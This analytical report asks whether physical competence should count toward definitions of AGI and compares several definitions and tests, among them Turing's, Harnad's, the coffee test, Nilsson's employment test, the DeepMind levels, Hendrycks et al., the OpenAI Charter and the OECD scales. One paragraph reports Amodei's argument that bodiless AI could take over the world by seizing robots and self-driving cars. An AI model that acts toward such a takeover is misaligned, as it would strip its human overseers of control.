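# Whether Physical Competence Belongs in the Definition of General Intelligence

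## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system with roughly human breadth of ability. The term has been popular since around 2000, but researchers have never agreed on which abilities it covers. For example, they haven't settled whether such a system must be able to do physical tasks, such as driving a van, cooking a meal or mending a pipe, or only the kind of work that people do at a computer.

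Two announcements in September 2026 made the point more urgent. On September 3, OpenAI released its AI model GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed it had reached AGI, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Three days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived.

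*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) found no particular definition, test or threshold of evidence in either Brockman's or Huang's statement. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", in remarks quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Huang had told a podcast host in March that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company, but his September post did not mention this definition, as Roytburg (2026) points out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

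OpenAI alone has published two definitions of AGI, and Information Age quotes both in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). The company's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Elsewhere, OpenAI has described it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

Under the charter definition, the answer depends on which economically valuable work counts. People do much of that work with their hands: they build, clean, nurse, drive and cook. If all of it counts, a system has to beat people at some of this physical work or at nearly all the rest. The launch demonstrations that Fried lists are all computer work. Astra formatted a legal contract, booked a tennis court, laid out a circuit board and made an animated car transmission in design software. If "work" means desk work, the remaining question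 is how well Astra does it, but the demonstrations show very little about physical jobs such as fitting a transmission into a car. A third definition, which Roytburg describes as widely cited, requires AGI to match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", so it doesn't consider physical jobs.

The verdict on Astra depends only partly on whether physical tasks count. Most of the critics who spoke up that month did not mention robots, and the three complaints that follow would stand even if the definition excluded every physical task. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and that he expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that nobody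 has a definition stable enough to measure a system against. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, had managed to move his old playlists from one music service to another, but that he had to watch over it for three hours.

### The terms

Physical competence, as used here, is the ability to perceive, move and handle things well enough to finish tasks in the physical world. A robot that can grip a cup but cannot clear the table has some of the necessary skills but little physical competence.

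A cognitive task is one whose difficulty lies in working something out, such as proving a theorem, drafting a contract or planning a route. Remote work is work that a person can do entirely through a computer and a network connection. The two overlap heavily but are not the same. A doctor who diagnoses a patient by examining them at the bedside is doing a cognitive task but not remote work. Remote work can also include physical tasks, such as digging a hole with a digger steered from an office a hundred miles away. Anyone who defines AGI by the work that can be done through a computer has to decide whether operating the digger counts.

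A robot's body is its hardware, including its motors, joints, grippers, sensors and power supply. Its controller is whatever turns sensor readings into commands for that hardware, and it can be a program, an AI model or a human with a joystick.

An experiment from the weeks after the launch shows the difference between the body and the controller. Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected Astra to a cheap robot arm with some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The arm was the body and Astra was the controller. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes the results after five attempts as astonishingly good. Astra also briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot control, ahead of models built specifically for robots. But it had to pause for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, which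 is far too slow for most robot tasks. This was a weakness of the controller, so a stronger arm would not have shortened the pauses. A gripper too weak to hold a brush would have been a weakness of the body, which improving Astra could not have fixed.

In the painting experiment, the model that moved the brush was the same one that filled in forms and formatted contracts, so "AI for computers" and "AI for robots" are not always two kinds of machine. People who ask whether AGI must include physical competence may therefore be asking about either a controller that could run a body if it had one, or a controller and a body that together get the job done. A system could meet one of these requirements and fail the other.

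### Causes, concepts and consequences

People who argue about bodies and intelligence often run three claims together.

The question can involve three different claims. The first, about causes, is that a system needs a body to become intelligent, perhaps because nobody can learn what weight or balance is by reading about it. The second, about the concept, is that physical skill is part of what "general intelligence" means, so a system without it falls short however it acquired its other abilities. The third, about consequences, is that a system without physical skill would matter less for jobs, growth or danger, whatever we call it.

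The causal and conceptual claims call for different evidence. Testing the causal claim means looking at how systems acquire their abilities. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text. His reason, as Musser reports it in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, is that predicting text well requires considerable knowledge of the world, and that a model with this knowledge can take on an open-ended range of requests. If he is right, the causal claim is doubtful, or at least needs weakening. Since people with bodies wrote the text, a body may still have been necessary, though not the machine's own. Neither outcome would refute the conceptual claim. A machine might get all its knowledge from books and still be unable to carry a tray across a room, and one would still have to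 decide whether that counts against its generality.

Whether the definition of general intelligence should include physical competence depends on what people use the word "intelligence" for, and on whether skill with objects belongs with reasoning and language or is a separate kind of thing. Experiments on learning cannot settle the question.

The claim about consequences is a matter for economists and engineers. Halperin, for example, hardly needs a list of tasks. He told Roytburg that AGI should be looked for in real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about one point to them. On that measure, physical tasks matter to the extent that growth depends on them. A system with no physical competence could fully deserve the name AGI and leave building sites much as they were, while a system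 that does not deserve the name could change the economy a great deal.

The things a learner needs in order to acquire an ability are not always part of that ability. Many children learn to add with wooden blocks, but moving blocks is not part of arithmetic. This distinction matters for one argument about physical competence. According to that argument, children learn what "heavy" and "fragile" mean by lifting things and breaking them, so real understanding comes from handling objects, and a system that cannot handle objects is therefore not generally intelligent. The first two steps are about where understanding comes from, while the conclusion is about what counts as having general intelligence. The conclusion follows only with the further premise that whatever a learner needs in order to acquire an ability is part of that ability.

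The inference also fails in the opposite direction. How a system acquired its abilities does not show whether it has all the abilities that the term "general intelligence" requires. Language models acquired theirs without hands, but it does not follow that hands are irrelevant to general intelligence.

The rest of this report covers the concept and the consequences. It discusses how minds come about only where someone bases a view about the concept on that question.

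### How the physical world dropped out

Earlier descriptions of humanlike machines assumed they would have physical skills. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "grease a car" and "have a fight" as well as read Shakespeare, tell a joke and play office politics. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes the prediction alongside the "coffee test", often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which requires a machine to walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

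Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that in the late 1990s and early 2000s some researchers felt their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, where IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov. They took up the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to call their colleagues back to the original aim of broadly capable, humanlike machines. But robots kept failing at simple handling of objects, an example of Moravec's paradox, that things easy for people are often hard for machines. Once it was obvious that these failures would continue, Mitchell says, common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world. AGI first came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

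This is one researcher's summary in a magazine interview. It includes no dates or count of definitions, and some tests have continued to require a body. But the later definitions in the same article fit the summary. In 2023, for instance, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AGI levels that graded systems on a "wide range of nonphysical tasks".

The field may have made its definition of general intelligence easier for machines to meet. A more charitable explanation is that researchers learned from earlier failures that handling objects and reasoning are separate abilities, and kept the name for reasoning, the one they were studying. Mitchell's account is compatible with both explanations, and neither settles whether the definition is a good one.

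The bar has also risen for how capable a system must be. Agüera y Arcas complains to Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean something well beyond human level, although how good a system is and how general it is are separate matters. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, while the first large language models could barely put a sentence together and were, in his view, already general. Physical competence is a question of breadth, so even a spectacular score in mathematics is no reply to someone who thinks AGI should be able to make coffee.

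### What a definition is for

Some researchers reject the whole discussion. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American. She argues that different problems call for different abilities, some of which interfere with one another. For example, young children learn fast and flexibly, and for the same reason plan badly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reports. If Gopnik is right, no fact of nature determines whether physical skill belongs in the definition. But people still use definitions of AGI, and one can ask which definition suits a particular use.

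One purpose of a definition of general intelligence is to describe a kind of mind. For that purpose, whether to include physical competence ought to depend on the best account of how abilities are related. If stacking a dishwasher and planning a journey rely on the same capacities, a description without physical competence is incomplete, but if they have little in common, including it only makes the description less clear.

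A definition can also set a target for research, as the people who brought the term into use intended, and targets influence what researchers work on and which work earns prestige. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative" that marked some researchers as doing meaningful work and everyone else as wasting time on limited goals, several of which later helped advance machine intelligence. Whether the target should include physical competence depends on what one wants people to build. If it is left out, robotics could be seen as one of the limited goals, and if it is included, a laboratory working only on reasoning has to explain why it has no robots.

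Forecasters need an event that people on opposite sides of a bet will both recognise when it happens, so a somewhat arbitrary definition with a clear test serves them better than a profound one without. Huang's billion-dollar company would nearly meet this need, but someone would have to settle how much human help is allowed. The writer and AI critic Gary Marcus and the researcher Miles Brundage came closer with a list of ten tasks. They would take success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality, as the AGI Society notes. Such a list can include a physical task or leave it out, but forecasters should specify which, because otherwise two people who say "AGI by 2030" may be predicting different things, one much harder than the other.

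Finally, the definition of AGI can matter for contracts and policy. The term once served as a trigger in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. When a reporter asked in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had that role, according to Siegler. Governments have also begun to mention AGI in official strategies. Mitchell told Scientific American that differing definitions could change how such policies apply, and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thinks it "simply impossible" to write one regulation that fits every definition.

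Whether a policy's definition of general intelligence should include physical competence depends on the danger or benefit the policy addresses. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" on its own cybersecurity risk scale, which means that it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. It doesn't need physical skills to do this, so a safety rule that applied only to systems with such skills would miss it. For a fund to retrain warehouse workers, however, a threshold that a system could cross without lifting a box would be a poor guide to when those workers need the money.

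## Definitions that count only cognitive work

Testing a machine's intelligence without looking at its body goes back to 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator in one room exchanges typed messages with two players in another. In the first version, the players are a man and a woman, and the interrogator has to work out which is which. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

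In Turing's imitation game, the players type their answers so that the interrogator cannot judge them by their bodies. Turing thought it an advantage that the game drew a "fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". Nobody could then make artificial skin indistinguishable from human skin, and he saw little point in giving it to a thinking machine even if somebody could. He did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The players may boast about their strength, but the interrogator cannot ask them to prove it.

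Turing's examples of skin, beauty and running speed are easy to exclude, because hardly anyone thinks they make a person more intelligent. He does not discuss skilled work with the hands, such as tying a knot or setting a broken bone, where it is less obvious that the mind contributes nothing. He expected questions and answers to suit almost every field of human activity. An interrogator can ask how to fit a waste pipe under a basin, but the answer won't show whether the player could fit one.

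Turing also drew a stricter line between physical and intellectual abilities than anyone did later. Only text passes between the rooms, so the interrogator cannot show the players a photograph or play them a tune. The test therefore excludes sight and hearing as well as touch and movement.

### Tasks and abilities

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. Gubrud wanted systems useful in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations where "a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". A machine that replaced only muscle would not have qualified. His wording leaves open how to treat jobs that require both muscle and intelligence, as most skilled trades do.

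Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind rank AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A "Competent AGI", the level they consider closest to most earlier ideas of AGI, does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and by "cognitive" they mean "non-physical". They write that the ability to do physical tasks "increases a system's generality, but should not be considered a necessary prerequisite" for AGI.

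Their two main reasons for this are modest. Most existing definitions already left the body out, and physical abilities seemed to be lagging behind the others. They accept that a machine might need a body to pick up some of the knowledge that cognitive tasks require, but they would then treat the body as a route to AGI, not as part of its definition. Neither reason has much bearing on generality itself. Agreement among earlier definitions is a reason to stick to common usage. The lag in robotics is a reason to expect that a definition that includes physical tasks would take longer to satisfy, which is no objection to such a definition.

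The scale also doesn't measure the extra generality that physical skill is supposed to bring. Its "general" column covers only non-physical tasks, so a system that learned to cook and lay bricks would stay at the same level. The scale can rank physical skill only as narrow AI. For instance, Morris and colleagues expect that a fully self-driving vehicle would be a narrow AI at one of the top two levels.

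Later versions made the exclusion more explicit. The Decoder summarised the original rule under the heading "Focus on cognitive and metacognitive tasks". Metacognitive tasks involve thinking about one's own thinking, such as knowing when to ask for help. By June 2024 the heading included the words "but not Physical", and a 2025 update kept the rule.

One can also define AGI by the abilities that tasks draw on. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) take this approach, and their widely cited standard is the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, memory, vision, hearing and speed, and each counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored 57%. They deliberately leave out motor skill and touch because they are interested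 in the "capabilities of the mind", not in the quality of its sensors or actuators (the parts that produce movement, such as motors).

"A Definition of AGI" (Hendrycks et al.) leaves out motor skills and touch because it aims to measure the mind rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors. This is a good reason to ignore a weak gripper or a cheap camera, but a worse reason to ignore skill. Two people with equally healthy hands can differ enormously at threading a needle, and much of the difference lies in how they control their hands. The reason also doesn't explain why the definition includes sight but not touch, since both depend on sensors. Hendrycks and colleagues test how a system interprets images, and one could also test how it interprets pressure readings from a fingertip.

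Their test still includes some movement. Its speed section covers reaction times and "pointer fluency", the ability to move a pointer, such as a virtual mouse, quickly and accurately. A person does this with the wrist and fingers. A system can therefore earn marks for moving a cursor to a target, but not for moving a physical object such as a spoon.

Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out specialised know-how, such as a radiologist's training, even though it is plainly cognitive. They want to describe what well-educated people can commonly do, and they distinguish this "human-level AI" from an AI that could do the work of the whole economy.

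*Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) also defends leaving out the body, using the example of disabled people. Its "Helen-Hawking model" of AGI is named after Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed. On this model, an AGI needs human-level cognition but not human-level senses or dexterity, and it could act through a screen, keyboard and mouse.

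Hawking's case is strong evidence against requiring physical competence. He had almost none, yet nobody doubted his general intelligence, so a definition he would have failed describes general intelligence poorly. Keller's case is weaker evidence. She learned language by touch, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out, and she would have lost nearly all their marks for vision and hearing, which make up a fifth of the total. If her case shows that any ability is optional, it shows that sight and hearing are, so it can't support a definition that leaves out touch but includes them.

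Google DeepMind's newest framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), includes movement again. It also lists ten abilities, which it calls cognitive faculties. One of them is "generation", the ability to produce outputs. This covers text, speech and motor control, which the paper defines as the ability to control "a body or robotic actuators". Three of its authors, including Morris, also worked on the 2023 paper, in which "cognitive" meant "non-physical".

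Burnell and colleagues would compare each system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and would treat a score below the median on any faculty as a significant weakness. Motor control is only one part of the generation faculty, and they have not yet decided how to combine the parts into a score, so it is unclear how much motor control matters in this framework. With a simple average, a system that wrote and spoke superbly but could not move a robot arm might still beat the median person. If the score were that of the weakest part, the same system would fall below the median. Burnell and colleagues also leave out the details of touch, smell and the sense of temperature, though they note that all three could be very useful to a system built for cooking or manufacturing.

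For now, the framework is a plan for measuring progress, and the profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest in March to get tests built, with $200,000 in prizes and results due on June 1. The contest covered the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing, which were learning, metacognition, attention, social cognition and executive functions such as planning. It did not cover generation, the faculty that includes motor control.

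### Workers without bodies

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, first published his definition of "powerful AI" in 2024 and repeated it in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and has "all the interfaces available to a human working virtually", including video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

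This definition covers many tasks in the physical world. Amodei includes "remote operations" among the things the system does through its interfaces, and he requires it to do all of them with more skill than the most capable humans. Read literally, this means the system must steer anything a person can steer from a computer, and do so better than the best human pilot or driver. He may not have meant to require this much, since his separate clause about robots requires only that the system can control them and doesn't specify how well. In its March 2025 recommendations to the White House, Anthropic listed controlling robots, laboratory equipment and manufacturing tools through digital connections as a separate ability of powerful AI.

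Amodei is not reassured by such systems' lack of bodies when he considers whether they could take over the world. He argues that they could seize control of existing robots such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research or build their own robots. He adds that people already do a great deal of work on behalf of others they have never met. His argument is about consequences, so someone could accept it and still think that a system without physical skill falls short of general intelligence.

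Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, uses a similar yardstick, the "drop-in remote worker". Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* (2026) explains it as an AI that one could hire for almost any remote job, including scientific research. Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) describes Aschenbrenner's idea of AGI as technology that can do and automate complex knowledge work at least as well as people. Both descriptions cover accountants and programmers, but they differ on someone who operates a crane remotely, since few people would call that knowledge work.

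### What counts as work

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". It does not limit this to work at a computer, so the ordinary meaning of the phrase includes paid physical work such as plumbing.

Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this. They concede that the phrase might cover robotics, but note that the company shut down its robotics research division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence, because the Charter dates from 2018 and OpenAI now has people working on robotics again, including Simonian, who gave Astra the paintbrushes.

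OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* provides better evidence for the narrow reading. It uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans" where the Charter has its clause about work, and people don't usually call a bricklayer smarter for laying bricks faster. But OpenAI has never withdrawn the Charter's wording in favour of this phrase. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated the mission in April without defining AGI.

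What a system must do to meet the definition depends heavily on whether all work counts or only desk work. Suppose that desk work makes up 60% of the value of all work, and that "most" means more than half. If only desk work counts, a system has to outperform people at just over half of it. If all work counts, a system that can do only desk work has to outperform people at more than five-sixths of it. If all work counts but desk work makes up only 40% of the total, even a system that outperforms people at every desk job also has to outperform them at more than a sixth of the physical work. In general, when all work counts and desk work is a share *s* of the total value, a system that can do only desk work has to outperform people at more than 0.5/*s* of it, which is impossible if *s* is a half or less.

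"Most" is also open to interpretation. Todd reads the Charter as requiring an AI that employers would prefer to a person for almost any job. That would rule out a system with no physical skill unless nearly all jobs were desk jobs. Morris and colleagues require more skill, but across a narrower range of tasks. They place the Charter's threshold at the second-highest level of their scale, where a system performs as well as the top 1% of skilled adults, and the scale covers only non-physical tasks.

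The Charter also gives no date for measuring the value of work, and that value depends on prices. If AI made desk work very cheap, desk work might make up a smaller share of the total value. A system that once met the wide reading could then fail it without getting any worse.

### Five tasks

The definitions differ on five tasks: reading an X-ray, playing a fast video game, flying a drone remotely, operating an excavator by remote control and plumbing a bathroom. In the table, "yes" means that success at the task counts towards meeting the definition. A system could fail some of these tasks and still meet several of the definitions, which require only "most" or "almost any" of what they cover.

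| Definition | X-ray | Video game | Remote drone | Remote excavator | Plumbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | Talk only | Talk only | Talk only | Talk only | Talk only |
| Morris and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | In part | In part | In part | In part | Planning and knowledge only |
| Burnell and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but little on touch |
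| Amodei | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only through robots or people |
| Drop-in remote worker | Yes | If it is a job | If it is a job | If it is a job | No |
| OpenAI Charter, all work | Yes | If someone pays | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Charter, no robotics | Yes | If someone pays | Unclear | Unclear | No |

The X-ray is the easiest case, because a doctor can read it at home and the difficulty lies in interpreting the image. Even so, Turing's interrogator could only describe the image in words. Hendrycks and colleagues would give credit for the visual perception and reasoning involved but not for the specialist medical knowledge, whereas Burnell and colleagues include medical knowledge in their list.

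A fast video game is non-physical because it takes place entirely on a computer, but a player can know exactly what to do and still lose by doing it too late. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as one of their ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring it separately, because it depends on hardware and the network as well as on thinking. A model that paused for seconds between moves, as Astra did when it painted, would lose marks for speed under Hendrycks's definition. Under Burnell's approach, it might still score well on its faculties but poorly on the separate speed measure.

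Todd lists flying a drone, along with navigating websites, among the cognitive tasks that AI systems could not manage in early 2026, and puts making a sandwich in a separate, physical category. Calling drone flying cognitive makes sense if one considers the pilot, who works at a screen, but the drone is a physical object that can crash. Morris and colleagues would count the task if "non-physical" means that the worker needs no body at the scene, and exclude it if the term means that nothing in the physical world has to move.

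The same doubt applies more strongly to the excavator, since the whole purpose of the job is to move earth. Definitions based on remote work avoid this doubt because the operator can do the job from an office, but they raise another about which remote workers count. The operator's job counts under Todd's description of the drop-in remote worker, but probably not under Kannegieter's description of knowledge work.

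Plumbing a bathroom is the most physical of the five tasks, but much of it is cognitive. The plumber has to find the old pipes, work out the slope of the waste pipe and decide what to do first. An AI with no plumbing skill could also get the bathroom finished by hiring a good plumber. Amodei's system can order materials and give people directions, and Todd counts organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom as a cognitive task. Under Amodei's definition, the hiring clearly counts as the system's work, but it is unclear whether the plumbing does too.

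### Three different lines

The terms "cognitive", "non-physical" and "remote" therefore cover different sets of tasks. Whether a task is cognitive depends on what makes it difficult, whether it is non-physical depends on what it moves or changes, and whether it is remote depends on where the worker can be. The video game is non-physical and remote, but its difficulty may come mostly from the need for quick reactions. The excavator job is remote but physical. Plumbing involves a lot of cognitive work that nobody can yet complete remotely.

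Morris and colleagues treat "cognitive" and "non-physical" as the same thing, but a physical task and a non-physical one can demand exactly the same ability. Suppose a pilot flies a drone in a good simulator and then flies a real one with the same controls. For a few minutes, the pictures on the screen and the movements of the sticks could be identical. A controller that can handle one flight can handle the other, yet only the simulated flight is non-physical. Real air has gusts that a simulator may leave out, but a better simulator would include them, and the simulated flight would still be non-physical.

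Another weakness of defining general intelligence by remote work is that the range of remote jobs changes with the machinery. Operating an excavator became remote work only after engineers added cameras and a communications link. If someone builds a plumbing robot that a person can steer from an office, plumbing will become remote work too, and an AI system will have to learn it to qualify as a drop-in remote worker. Amodei's definition has the same problem, because it requires a system to be able to control whatever robots exist. Anyone who uses one of these definitions to compare AI systems from different years has to specify which machines the systems may operate, or the standard will rise as robot bodies improve.

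## Definitions and tests that require physical skill

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1991) proposed a Total Turing Test in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*. It requires a machine to have all of our linguistic and robotic capacities, so the machine must talk as we do and also recognise, handle and move among things as we do. Harnad argues that we can't look into another person's mind, so we judge by behaviour whether they have one. If something can do everything that a body with a mind can do, and we can't tell the two apart, we have no good reason to doubt that it has a mind too. Turing's test covers only a small part of what people do, because its players can only write to the interrogator.

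Harnad's main reason comes from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. The rulebook tells him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to those that come in. His answers could be perfect although he understands none of them. Harnad concludes that a mindless program could pass Turing's test, but he thinks the Total Turing Test escapes this argument. The man can do all the work of a conversation program by following rules, but seeing a cup and picking it up also takes cameras and motors, which rule-following can't replace.

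Harnad later ranked the Total Turing Test as the third of four levels in *Does Mind Piggyback on Robotic and Symbolic Capacity?* (1995). From lowest to highest, the levels are toy models that copy some fragment of human performance, Turing's written test, the Total Turing Test, and a machine that also matches people internally, down to its nerve cells and molecules. He considers the written test too weak, partly because its words may have no connection to the things they stand for. He considers matching the nerve cells too strict, because we don't know which facts about the brain matter, if any do. People judge each other at the level of the Total Turing Test every day, and evolution works at that level too, since natural selection acts on what organisms do, not directly on their minds.

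This argument is about having a mind, which is different from having a wide range of abilities. Someone could agree with Searle about the man in the room and still use "AGI" for any program that does all the desk work a person can do. Harnad also holds that only private experience gives evidence of consciousness, so no test of behaviour makes a mind even probable. If he is right, it is hard to see why a test of speech and movement should convince us more than a test of speech alone.

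The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000) that Harnad's addition was unnecessary. In his view, only something with a body and life experience much like ours could pass a rigorous version of Turing's written test, so the test was already too hard to be useful. He compared it to testing strength by asking people to lift a gigantic rock. Anyone who lifted it would be strong, but if nobody could, replacing it with a heavier rock of 25 tonnes would not improve the test.

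French claims that a player without a body wouldn't know what to write, even though the interrogator sees only text. Language models have made this claim less plausible, since they have learned a great deal about bodily life from people's descriptions of it. The AGI Society counts results from earlier GPT models as evidence on the imitation game, though a very determined interrogator might still identify them as machines.

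In *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, Cohen (2005) found it paradoxical that critics who think Turing's test set AI on the wrong track also want broader, harder tests. The better-known proposals that followed are broader in that they include physical work, but they are much simpler to describe than Harnad's.

### Coffee, college and jobs

*What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, traces the coffee test to an interview Steve Wozniak gave to PC World in July 2007. Wozniak predicted that no robot would ever manage to "walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee". Other people turned this into a test, but it has no official rules on how many houses the robot must visit, how long it may take, or whether it may ask the owner where the filters are.

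The test is demanding because the kitchen is unfamiliar. A vending machine can make coffee, but a robot in a strange kitchen has to find the coffee, work out how the machine opens and cope with a cupboard door that sticks. The Foresight Institute's *AI: How Close Are We?* describes the test as a simple way to sum up the complexity and adaptability that a robot needs. It doubts that any robot of the time could pass, but suggests that programmers were close to being able to program any specific skill that a typical person could learn. If that was right, a robot's success at making coffee in its own laboratory is little evidence of adaptability.

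The coffee test fails as a definition of general intelligence because it excludes some intelligent people and admits narrow machines. Hawking could not have passed it, but a robot that made coffee in every house in the country and could do nothing else would pass. Passing the test is better understood as a sign of general intelligence. When Wozniak proposed it, it was natural to assume that any machine able to pass could do many other things too, but that assumption weakens once engineers start building robots for kitchens.

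The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested a broader test in 2012, which MIRI considers probably harder. A robot has to enrol at a human university, take classes in the same way as the other students, and get its degree. How much physical skill this takes depends on the degree. A chemistry student has to pour, weigh and heat things in a laboratory, while a philosophy student needs little physical skill beyond getting to class. The test requires a body, but a robot could avoid most of the physical work by choosing a degree like philosophy.

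Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an employment test in 2005. It requires machines to do the paid jobs that people ordinarily do, and he would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. He reasoned that machines with true human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things that humans do, and that jobs are a large and well-documented sample of those things.

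OpenAI's Charter also defines AGI by work, but leaves open whether manual work counts. Nilsson's test includes it, since two of the six example jobs on his lecture slides, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, are manual. The others are meeting planner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. Nilsson also counts jobs, whereas the Charter's definition uses economic value, so a roofer's helper matters as much in his test as a financial examiner. A fall in the price of desk work would not affect his test unless desk jobs disappeared.

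### The model car

Forecasters need something that they can check, and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus has an unusually specific physical test. The prediction market Manifold copied the wording for a question of its own, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* sets out four requirements:

- The system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which people may send text, images and audio, and in which the judges try hard to unmask it.
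- It must put together a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent.
- On a large set of exam questions covering many fields, it must get at least 75% right in every field and 90% on average.
- It must solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

The question requires a single system to do all of this, not four specialised programs joined together. The system must be integrated enough to, for example, report on its progress and name the parts while it assembles the car.

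The conditions for the car test are generous. The system gets instructions that a human could read and "appropriate actuators", meaning a suitable body, so of all the tests here, this one comes closest to testing the controller alone. One success is enough, even after many failed attempts. The system can also work at a bench that its developers have arranged, with good light and every part in its place. The coffee test requires less delicate handling, but the robot's developers don't get to arrange the kitchen.

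The car is meant to show "general robotic capabilities", and it is a reasonable choice because a kit has many small parts that go together in a fixed order, and a badly fitted part early on can spoil everything that follows. But a finished model car would not show that its builder could bathe a patient or lay a carpet. The question can also resolve without a car if the developers state confidently and credibly that their system could meet all the requirements, or if a majority of a committee of the question's author and two AI experts decides that it does.

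### Separate scores

In *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025), the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rates AI on nine separate scales rather than giving a single verdict. Each scale runs from 1 to 5, with level 5 at or near the full human ability. Seven cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition, knowledge and memory, and vision. The other two cover manipulation of objects and "robotic intelligence".

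The manipulation scale covers handling objects. A level 1 robot moves cereal boxes between positions that someone has taught it, and a level 2 robot picks up toy blocks scattered on a table. Setting a table is level 3, unloading a dishwasher is level 4, and helping a person get dressed is level 5. The robotic intelligence scale covers how well a robot combines movement, perception, language and problem solving to pursue a goal. Hospital transport robots are at level 2, robots that could help assemble furniture would be at level 3, and a home assistant for a disabled person would need level 5.

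The OECD put the best existing robots at about level 2 on both scales. Factory arms did well at fixed tasks in controlled surroundings but had trouble with fragile or oddly shaped objects. Delivery robots could handle mapped routes but not unexpected events. For manipulation, the OECD's expert found eleven suitable benchmark tasks for the lower levels but no benchmark that fully covered levels 4 or 5.

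Language models were at about level 3 for language. That rating covers systems of GPT-4o's generation, so it is badly out of date. The OECD published the whole set as a beta version and expected it to need further work with AI researchers and psychologists to build agreement and keep up with the field.

The scales do not fully separate physical from mental ability, so a system without physical skill could lose marks even on scales that seem to have nothing to do with robots. The social interaction scale, for example, measures whether a system has a body. GPT-4o was at level 2 on that scale, partly because it had no body. Sony's robot dog AIBO, which has a body but is worse at solving social problems, was also at level 2. The level 4 description for knowledge and memory mentions household tasks and care for the elderly.

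### One system, three kinds of result

These tests differ in which abilities they include and how they combine the results. Some require success on every item, so failing one means failing the test. Others report each ability separately and leave the overall judgment to the reader. Others average the scores, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

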